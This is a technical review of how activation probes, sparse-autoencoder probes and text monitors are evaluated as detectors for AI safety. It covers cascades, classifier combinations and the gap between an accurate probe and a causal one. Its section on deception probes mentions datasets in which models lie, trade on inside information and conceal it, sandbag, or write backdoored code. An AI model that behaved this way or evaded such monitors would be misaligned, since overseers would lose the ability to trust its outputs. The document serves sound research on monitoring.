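| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.89 |
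| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Without the SAE probe, the evaluator selects logistic regression, which has a test AUROC of 0.90. With the SAE probe available, the evaluator selects it instead and the test AUROC drops to 0.87, so the probe's added value is −0.03. If the evaluator selected by test AUROC, the added value could never be negative, because adding a method to the list cannot lower the maximum. Almost any new method would then appear to help on a few datasets.

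The 113 datasets cover tasks from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another, and they average 1,945 test examples each. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help little when labels are plentiful, so they also tested four harder settings.

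| Regime | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver test | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | Quiver test | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No improvement |
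| Shifted test data | Translated or altered texts, 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two regimes use direct comparisons because their validation data no longer resemble the test data. In the other regimes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on as many as 40 datasets in some settings, so these probes had many chances to improve the results.

The test may be slightly biased against SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues added several at once, which makes it more likely that one of them scores best on validation data by luck and then scores lower than expected on test data. They acknowledge this, and point out that SAE probes also trailed in a direct comparison of test scores, without any selection.

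A more basic limitation is that the test doesn't measure the value of a detector that helps only in combination with another. In the first table, the weak detector with unrelated errors would never be chosen over the first detector, although using both catches 11 more positives in every hundred. The quiver result therefore shows that SAE probes are rarely a better choice than an ordinary probe, but it doesn't rule out a gain from combining their scores. A large gain seems unlikely, though, because an SAE computes its latents from the same activation that the other probes receive, so the latents can't contain information the activation lacks. They could help only by making the concept easier to learn. That should matter most when labels are scarce, which is one of the settings where the researchers found no gain.

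### Letting the baseline pool too

Earlier work was more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues (2024) reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text, and did the same with each number in the activation for their baseline. The 113-dataset study mostly used the last token alone.

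Taking the maximum over tokens for both methods handicaps the activation baseline. A latent is supposed to respond to one recognisable concept, so its maximum shows whether that concept occurred anywhere in the text. A single coordinate of an activation usually has no such meaning, and the maxima of different coordinates may come from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling activations this way works poorly.

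To see how much the baseline mattered, they compared three setups on a random selection of their datasets.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Pooling raised the SAE probes' win rate about ninefold, but more than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline could pool too. The paper reports using 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% would be a change on only about five datasets. The win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. Still, the comparison shows how an evaluator who adds pooling only to the new method can mistake the benefit of pooling for a benefit of SAEs.

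Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes outperform baselines, in their case on safety-related datasets. They pooled over tokens, used every latent, and reduced each one to active or inactive. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the baselines in that study used a single token, and that reducing latents to active or inactive made no significant difference in their own tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that both groups examined pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why their conclusions differ. Settling the disagreement would require both studies to use the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier.

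Better autoencoders might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues found that among eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Another possible defence of SAEs is that the fault may lie with the assumption that language models represent concepts as directions, and not with the autoencoder. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built to satisfy that assumption. Each activation is the sum of about 34 directions from a set of 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, so the true features behind it are known. Some directions tend to occur together, and some occur only when a broader one does.

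In one test, each sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent was matched to the known feature closest to it in direction and scored as a detector of that feature. The best type of SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, to imitate real SAEs, which probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable. Logistic regression was trained on labels for each feature, while the SAE latents were trained without labels, and any activation above zero counted as a detection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also scored single latents instead of probes on 16 or 128 of them. Their result shows that SAEs can mix concepts together even when every concept is a direction, but it doesn't measure what an SAE probe would add to an ordinary probe.

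### Giving a monitor the probe's scores

All of these methods use activations, so the SAE results don't settle whether activations add anything to a text-based monitor. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, measure this by running the same monitor twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates a response for deception from the text alone, then rates it again with access to a deception probe's scores. The boost is

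performance with text and probe scores − performance with text alone.

Both runs use the same monitor, so the difference can't come from a stronger judge or a different context, as it could in a comparison between a probe and a separate monitor.

They used the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on five datasets:

- role-plays that give the model a reason to lie,
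- deceptive claims diluted with many honest ones,
- an assistant that trades on inside information and then lies about it or confesses,
- deliberate underperformance on questions about dangerous knowledge,
- programming solutions that may contain a hidden backdoor.

The monitor generally did better with the probe scores, but on the backdoored code it did better without them. Adding the scores can hurt if the monitor gives them too much weight. A probe trained on deceptive statements may detect little in code, and a monitor that relies on it anyway will make new mistakes. The boost therefore depends on both what the probe detects and how well the monitor uses the scores. To separate the two, an evaluator could also use a fitted regression to combine the probe scores with the monitor's ratings, since the regression would give a useless probe little weight. Another useful control would be to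 give the monitor probe scores from randomly chosen other responses, which would show whether the extra number changes its ratings even when it carries no information.

The study's best-known figures are for the probe alone and don't measure the boost. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a 1% FPR when its scores were averaged over the whole response. As in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study, the threshold for the 97% recall was set on separate control data, while the AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones.

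Adding activations may only slightly improve a monitor that is already strong. In the Aletheia contest, adding internal information to EleutherAI's text-based method raised its AUROC by 0.019.

### Paired comparisons

Small gains in recall are hard to distinguish from luck, but comparing two detectors case by case can make this much easier. Suppose two detectors have the same false positive rate on the same negatives. Of 300 positives, the first catches 240 (80%) and the second 252 (84%). The 95% intervals for their recalls overlap, at about 75.5–84.5% and 79.9–88.1%, and a test that treated the results as coming from separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.20.

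Both detectors scored the same 300 texts, and most of the uncertainty in each recall comes from which texts were sampled. A sample with many difficult positives lowers both recalls. The evaluator can remove this shared uncertainty by counting how often the detectors agree.

| | Second detector catches it | Second detector misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detector catches it | 232 | 8 |
| First detector misses it | 20 | 40 |

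The 272 cases on which the detectors agree don't help to show which one is better. If they were equally good, each of the 28 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 5.14,

which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.036, which is the safer figure with so few disagreements. The second detector's lead is four points, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 7.4.

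The same table shows how much the first detector could add to the second. It catches 8 positives that the second misses, so together they catch 260 of the 300, or 86.7%. If the detectors had the same recalls but disagreed more often, combining them would catch more positives, but it would be harder to tell which was better. Suppose the second alone caught 40 positives and the first alone caught 28. Their recalls would still be 84% and 80%, but the p-value would rise to about 0.15, so the evaluator could no longer be confident that the second was better. Together, they would catch 280 positives, or 93.3%.

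These totals are the most that a combination could catch with the thresholds unchanged. A combination that flags an example whenever either detector does also includes the false positives of both. If each detector flags 1% of negatives, the combination flags between 1% and 2%. The evaluator therefore has to raise the thresholds until the combination also flags 1% of negatives before comparing recalls.

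McNemar's test assumes the cases are independent. When many share a template or task, the evaluator can instead resample whole groups, as described earlier, and recompute the difference between the detectors each time. This also works for AUROC, as long as each resample uses the same texts for both detectors.

### Comparing detectors at equal cost

A comparison of detectors should cover computation as well as accuracy when one uses far more computation than the other. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect high-stakes conversations. It performed worse than the best prompted monitor but used a tiny fraction of the computation. They compared it with monitors of many sizes on six datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with tool use. The probes and fine-tuned monitors were trained on synthetic conversations, so they had to generalise to these datasets.

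The probe had a higher average AUROC than every monitor with one billion parameters, prompted versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. It had a lower average AUROC than prompted Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false positive rate, prompted Llama-3.1-8B did better than the probe. The fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B also generalised worse than the smaller fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers suspect that they hadn't tuned its training settings enough. Some of the monitors that lost to the probe might have beaten it with more work.

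The probe improved when its training data included examples from the datasets it would be tested on. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more the probe outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This shows that a probe with some relevant labels can outperform a monitor that uses more compute but has no such labels. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the same examples to the fine-tuned monitors, so the result doesn't show that activations are better than text.

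A company doesn't have to choose between the two. In a cascade, a cheap detector scores everything and passes on only some cases to an expensive one. If the probe costs c₁ per conversation, the monitor costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share q, the average cost is

c₁ + qc₂.

A probe uses almost no extra compute, so a company with enough compute to run a small monitor on all its traffic could instead screen the traffic with a probe and send a tenth of it to a monitor that uses ten times as much compute per input.

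McKenzie and colleagues send the monitor the conversations whose probe scores are least certain. They rank all conversations by probe score, take the share q closest to the median, and average the probe's and the monitor's scores for those. The rest keep the probe's score. At q = 40%, the monitor processes everything between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

In a cascade with the probe, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well checking 40% of conversations as it did alone on all of them. In general, the cascades matched monitors stronger than the probe with a half to a third of the compute. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B improved the results even though it was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different errors. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B was the only monitor the cascade could not beat. The cascade came close to its accuracy, so the benefit of activations there was much lower compute.

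Sending the middle of the ranking to the monitor works here because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the uncertain ones lie near the median. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, those near the median would be ordinary, and the monitor would mostly check harmless conversations. A company with such traffic would do better to send the conversations whose scores are close to the alarm threshold.

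### A probe and Gemini on cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues do this with two thresholds. Their cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. It sends prompts that score in between to a Gemini model to classify. The next table compares the probe they selected with three prompted Gemini models. The weighted error, described earlier, puts the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

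| Detector | Weighted error | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 13.51% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 20.85% | 13.42% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 25.50% | 11.37% | 27.41% | 55.41% |

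The probe was more accurate overall than the smallest Gemini model and less accurate than the other two, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper also claims that another of its probes outperforms all the language models, but its results table lists a weighted error of 2.50% for that probe, which is higher than the errors for Flash and Pro.

Compared with Flash, the probe flagged half as many harmless security questions but missed almost twice as many multi-turn attacks. Combining the two might therefore help, but these averages can't confirm it because they don't show which prompts each detector got wrong. For example, Flash and the probe each missed 8.58% of the short attacks, but those could be the same attacks or entirely different ones.

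The cascade results suggest that the probe and Flash make many different errors. When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Flash, the weighted error fell below that of either alone, but after a certain point, deferring more cases raised it again. If the two had mostly made the same mistakes, deferring more cases to Flash, the more accurate detector, should have kept lowering the error until Flash decided every case. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's inference cost.

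The size of the gain is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the methods may not be reliable. They also found the best amount of deferral by comparing thresholds on test data, which slightly favours the cascade. A paired comparison on the same prompts would probably distinguish the methods better than the separate error bars do.

The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, including harmless security questions, and the researchers kept the best of 100 training runs on validation data. The Gemini models had a fixed prompt and returned only a yes or no, so the researchers couldn't adjust their thresholds to suit the weighted error. Eight other prompts didn't significantly improve the results, but comparing the probe with a Gemini model fine-tuned on the same examples would have been a stronger test of what the activations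 add.

Training costs can matter as well as running costs. Another probe, trained on very long prompts, had a weighted error of 2.38%, but those prompts made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, with a pooling rule designed to handle long ones.

### A probe added to Claude's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that activations add something to a fine-tuned text classifier. Anthropic researchers trained classifiers to detect exchanges in which a Claude model gives help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained a small text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, another about a third of its size, and a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested these on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to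 obtain such help, with each detector's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

Alone, the probe was better than the smaller text classifier and nearly as good as the Haiku one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. To combine two detectors, the researchers took a weighted average of their scores before the conversion to probabilities:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.

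Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier improved performance modestly, and adding the probe improved it much more. The first combination is a control that most studies of added value lack, and it shows that the probe's gain came from more than averaging two detectors. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. This matches the case in the first table where a detector helps because its errors are different.

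Cunningham and colleagues chose α for each pair on the test set, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations. Equal weights were almost as good for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this can't account for much of that pair's gain. A bigger uncertainty is that the probe uses activations from Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier, so some of what it adds may come from Sonnet's better understanding of the text. Comparing it with a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet would show how much, but that classifier would need far more compute to run.

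In the system built for production, a probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a Haiku classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The table compares it with three earlier systems and lists computation relative to the oldest.

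| System | Relative computation | Share of traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new system, which adds a probe, needs about 40 times less computation than the single text classifier. Anthropic's own summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports that running it adds about 1% to computation. The system would have refused one exchange in 2,000, a higher rate than two of the earlier systems. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the refusal rate is only an upper limit on false alarms.

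Only part of the 40-fold saving comes from activations. The cascade of two text classifiers had already cut the computation by a factor of 5.4, helped by newer models and a more efficient pipeline, and the probe cut it by a further factor of 8. In the older cascade, the first classifier accounted for about 77% of the computation, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units, and the second used the other 6.4 to check about 10% of traffic. The probe replaces the first classifier and uses almost no computation. It escalates only about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the second classifier's computation to 6.4 × 5.5 / 10 = 3.5 units, the total in the table.

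A first stage that only counted words would also use almost no compute. Before crediting the compute savings to activations, an evaluator should replace the probe with a word-count classifier and measure how much traffic it has to escalate to catch the same share of harmful exchanges.

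## Why an accurate direction need not be one the model uses

A probe can be worth adding to a monitoring system, as Anthropic's was, whether or not the model uses the direction it reads. The causal claim needs more than accuracy, although people often infer it from accuracy alone. Written out in full, the inference has four steps:

1. A probe with weights w accurately classifies held-out examples of a concept.
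2. Therefore the activations contain information about that concept.
3. Therefore w is the direction in which the model stores the information.
4. Therefore the model uses w to produce its output.

Each "therefore" depends on an assumption that can be false.

| Conclusion | What it assumes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The activations contain the concept | Nothing else in the data predicts the label | A toxicity probe reads whether a text is about politics |
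| The concept lies along w | The probe puts weight only where activations change with the concept | The probe puts weight on a number that helps it cancel noise |
| The model uses w | Later layers act on whatever the activations contain | A model translates an abusive email and does nothing with its toxicity |

### Reading a correlate

Many of the lie-detection probes described earlier partly detected whether the model was following its instructions. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can use a correlate of a concept even when the concept itself is easy to detect and the correlate can't improve accuracy.

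The proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. Some features of the activation respond to the concept and the rest don't, with no mixing between them, and the concept's own features separate the training examples perfectly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, so training chooses the boundary whose nearest examples are as far away as possible. If another feature happens to match the label on those nearest examples, training gives it weight because this moves them further from the boundary, even though accuracy doesn't improve.

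In this invented toxicity dataset, one feature measures how insulting a text is, and another is 1 if the text is about politics and −1 if it is about football. The last two columns give each text's distance from the boundary, which is negative on the harmless side.

| Training text | Insult | Topic | Probe on insult alone | Probe with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild insult about politics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
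| Severe insult about football | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Blunt but harmless remark about football | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Friendly remark about politics | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both probes classify every text correctly. Max-margin training selects the one with equal weights because its nearest examples are 1.41 from the decision boundary instead of 1. If the four kinds of text are equally common, topic doesn't correlate with toxicity overall. It still gets weight because it matches the label on the borderline texts. On a mild insult about football, with values (1, −1), the equal-weight probe scores exactly 0, which is on the boundary, while the probe on insult alone would classify the text as toxic.

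Most evaluators use logistic regression, which can often fit the training data perfectly. When it can, it approaches the max-margin solution if trained long enough without a penalty on large weights.

Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without the proof's assumptions. In one, they trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another without using negation words such as "never". They then repeatedly removed from its activations the directions that a probe for negation used. This should not have affected the classifier, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's training data, its accuracy eventually fell to chance. The probe must therefore have been using features of contradiction as well. Accuracy did not fall to chance when the two were uncorrelated, so the drop can't be explained just by the number of directions removed, though removing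 many can damage any classifier.

The proof also suggests a remedy. When the concept has a single feature, the probe uses the correlate only if the correlate matches the labels on the nearest examples. Adding mild insults about football and blunt but harmless remarks about politics to the invented dataset would therefore reduce the topic's weight to zero.

### Cancelling noise

Even a probe that reads only the intended concept can point away from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix S, which records how the numbers in an activation vary, alone and together, within a class. The best possible score for ranking examples is the ratio of the two probability densities. Its logarithm is

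−½(x − μ₊)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ₊) + ½(x − μ₋)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ₋).

Because both classes have the same S, the terms in xᵀS⁻¹x cancel when we multiply this out. What remains is dᵀS⁻¹x plus a constant, where d = μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference. The best classifier is therefore linear, with weights

w = S⁻¹d.

This is the covariance-adjusted variant of the mean-difference probe from the start of the report. It points along d only in special cases, such as when all the numbers vary equally and independently.

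Take activations with just two numbers, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Let d = (1, 0), so that the second number has the same average in both classes. Then

S⁻¹d = (1, −0.9) / 0.19,

which is proportional to (1, −0.9). Any direction w separates the class averages by w · d / √(wᵀSw) standard deviations, and the earlier formula converts this to an AUROC.

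| Direction | Difference between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Separation | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| S⁻¹d, scaled to (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

The second number alone would have an AUROC of 0.5, but it is useful because it measures most of the noise in the first. For example, the first number might rise with both insults and slang, and the second with slang alone. A friendly message full of slang, at (1.2, 1.3), looks toxic from the first number, but the probe subtracts the slang and scores it 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.03. A formally worded insult at (0.3, −0.8) looks harmless from the first number, but the probe scores it 1.02.

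Now suppose the model's later layers act only on the first number, and the model refuses to continue when that number exceeds 0.5. The model would refuse the friendly message and continue with the formal insult, the reverse of what the probe's scores suggest. Changing the second number would change the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. Within each class, the correlation between the probe's score and the number that controls refusal is only √0.19, or 0.44. Moving an activation one unit along the probe's direction raises the first number by 0.74, compared with 1 for the same move along d.

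Another model could have the same activations at this layer but later layers that do subtract 0.9 times the second number. This is quite plausible, since cancelling noise often improves text prediction. The probe would have the same weights and AUROC on both models, but its direction would match the one used by the second model and not the one used by the first. No amount of labelled data from this layer could distinguish the two models.

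### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings and treat the weights as a map of where a mental process happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. One records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who read these weights as a map would wrongly conclude that both sensors record the signal. In another example, a sensor whose average doesn't differ between the classes gets twice the weight of the informative one.

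Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights w that extracts a score s = w · x from the data. A pattern is a vector a that gives how strongly each measured number changes with the score. For a single score, they derive the pattern from the filter:

a = Σw / var(s),

where Σ is the covariance of the data over both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one number and the score, divided by the score's variance. In the two-number example with equally common classes, Σw = (0.44, 0) and var(s) = 0.44, so a = (1, 0). The filter puts almost as much weight on the second number as on the first, but the pattern correctly shows that only the first changes with the concept.

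Under the assumptions used to derive w = S⁻¹d, the pattern points along the mean difference. An evaluator who wants to describe how activations change with a concept should therefore report the pattern rather than the probe's weights. However, the pattern corrects only for noise. If a toxicity probe actually detects politics, its pattern will show how activations change with politics. The model might use neither the direction of the weights nor that of the pattern.

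Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much the difference matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so their estimate of S had no inverse. They used

w = (S + λI)⁻¹d

instead, where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one adjusts more for covariance. In the two-number example, λ = 1 would give a direction proportional to (1, −0.45), with an AUROC of 0.87.

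For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, AUROC was highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to the average variance per dimension. Along the mean difference, it was only 0.60 to 0.89. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models with these directions, comparing them at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, but the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

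A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which parts of its direction matter. *Decodability is Not Causality*, the study that split a true/false probe into SAE latents, compared the 100 latents most aligned with the probe and the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 latents were on both lists, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Part of the mismatch arises because ranking latents by alignment ignores how active they are. A latent that is almost never active adds little to the probe's score, however well it aligns with the weights.

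### Information that goes unused

Even if the probe reads the concept along the direction in which the concept changes the activations, the information may only be left over from earlier layers. For example, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but the effect of changing the activations was concentrated in part of the network and largest at layer 5.

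The classic evidence comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020). In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, they trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then checked whether a probe could find that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took about 70,000 training pairs from a large public dataset, keeping only those with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences, with different verbs in the training and test sets. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

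| Network | Tense, varied in training | Tense, constant in training | Subject number, varied | Subject number, constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Recurrent network, average state | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 78.9% |

The probes did almost as well on networks that did not need the property for their task. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense for the averaging network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy differed little between networks trained on data where tense varied and networks trained on data where it did not.

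They also tried an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the inserted "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. This may be because smaller networks have less room for irrelevant information. If so, modern language models have plenty of room, with thousands of numbers per activation.

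These networks were small and trained for one task. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so almost any property of language is useful to it somewhere. It is therefore more likely than they were to make some use of a concept that a probe can find. But the causal claim is about a particular kind of output, such as a refusal or a lie, and the model may use the concept only for other outputs. Papers on current models, such as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), still cite the study for this warning.

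Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 12 linguistic concepts during the training of two small language models. They measured how well a probe could read each concept and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with random directions. Probe performance usually rose throughout training, but for some concepts, such as parts of speech, sensitivity peaked early and then declined. It mostly stayed higher than for random directions, which suggests that predictions usually depend at least a little on what probes can read.

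Another approach is to compare the probe with the model's own answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks a model whether one event causes another, then repeats the question with the events swapped. It trains a probe on the activations from which the model produces its "Yes" or "No", and reports that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers. If the probe is right where the model's answer is wrong, the information was available but did not determine the answer, though it may have influenced the answer too weakly to change it.

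### When a low score hides a causal role

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes decodability as necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Calling it necessary is reasonable if that means some classifier, however complex, could detect the concept from the activations the model uses, but it is wrong for the linear probes that the paper trains.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the model treats a statement as true and −1 if it treats the statement as false. The second is 1 if the model's reply asserts the statement and −1 if the reply denies it. The reply is a lie when the two numbers differ.

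| The model treats the statement as | Its reply | Activation | Lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Asserts it | (1, 1) | No |
| False | Denies it | (−1, −1) | No |
| True | Denies it | (1, −1) | Yes |
| False | Asserts it | (−1, 1) | Yes |

If the four cases are equally common, lies and honest replies both average (0, 0), so the mean difference is zero. Every linear direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the product of the two numbers separates lies from honest replies perfectly, and the next layer could compute and use it. A linear probe might then succeed one layer later, so a linear probe's failure at a single layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent lying.

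A concept may also be spread over many features, none of which looks important alone. Under the normal model, 50 features with unrelated errors and an AUROC of 0.60 each would have a combined AUROC of 0.96, but an evaluator who tested them one at a time might dismiss them all. The information may also be at an earlier token, where it is available to the model's attention layers but not to a probe on the last token.

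A direction can even matter more than another that classifies better, as the mean difference did in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiments.

### When a detector needs a causal role

Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon deciding where to cut with an engineer building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through brain signals. The surgeon has to know which tissue produces a function, while the engineer only has to decode the patient's intention accurately and can use any sensor that helps. A company that wants an alarm for toxic messages is in the engineer's position. It would be foolish to choose a direction with an AUROC of 0.76 over one with 0.95 just because the model acts on the weaker one.

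But cancelling noise helps only while the noise follows the same pattern as in training. In the next table, the probe's weights stay at (1, −0.9) while the correlation between the two numbers changes.

| Correlation in new data | AUROC of the probe | AUROC along d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A change in the average can hurt the probe's performance more than a change in the correlation. Suppose the company opens a new forum where everyone uses more slang, which raises the second number by 1 in both classes and leaves the first unchanged. Every probe score falls by 0.9, while the scores of a detector along d stay the same. The probe's AUROC stays at 0.95, but its recall at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 87% to 18%.

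Correlates carry a similar risk, and Kumar and colleagues propose a way to measure it. The evaluator tests the probe only on examples where the usual link is broken, such as insults about football and harmless remarks about politics, and compares its accuracy with that of a clean probe trained on a single topic. The spuriousness score is

| 1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the clean probe |.

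If the probe is right on 60% of these examples and the clean probe on 80%, the score is 0.25. The evaluator has to suspect a correlate and label it before computing the score, so the score can't be used to find correlates that nobody has thought of.

Knowing that the model uses a direction could help protect against unknown cues, particularly for concepts that concern the model's own behaviour. If a model can't tell a certain kind of lie without activating some feature, a detector that reads the feature should keep working when the topic or style changes. A detector that reads a by-product of lying may not, and further training could remove the by-product without making the model more honest. The argument is much weaker for toxicity, because a text can be toxic whether or not the model uses that information.

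Even for lies, showing that a direction has a causal role does not replace out-of-distribution tests. The model may itself rely on a cue that fails on new data, or it may produce the same lie in several ways, only one of which involves the feature. If two probes score similarly on new sources, a company could reasonably prefer the one whose direction affects the model's behaviour. If the other probe scores clearly better, its score is stronger evidence than a causal role about how well it will perform in use.

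## Testing a direction's causal role

To find out whether a direction affects a model's behaviour, an evaluator has to change activations along it while the model runs, then compare the output with that of an unchanged run. Erasing the direction tests whether a behaviour depends on variation along it. Steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the activations, tests whether the direction can change the behaviour. Swapping the value along the direction between two matched inputs tests whether the direction carries the difference between them. In the formulas below, x is an activation and w is a direction of length 1.

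### Controls

Suppose an evaluator erases a toxicity direction and the model then refuses fewer abusive requests. The model may have used the direction to decide what to refuse, or the edit may have damaged the model so badly that it no longer refuses anything.

Repeating the edit with random directions of equal size helps to tell these apart. For erasure, equal size means removing the same number of directions, and for steering it means adding a vector of the same length. This control is easy to pass, though, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.01. Adding a small random vector therefore barely changes the activation along the directions the model uses. Harder controls include a direction for an unrelated concept and a random vector large enough to disturb the model as much as the tested one does.

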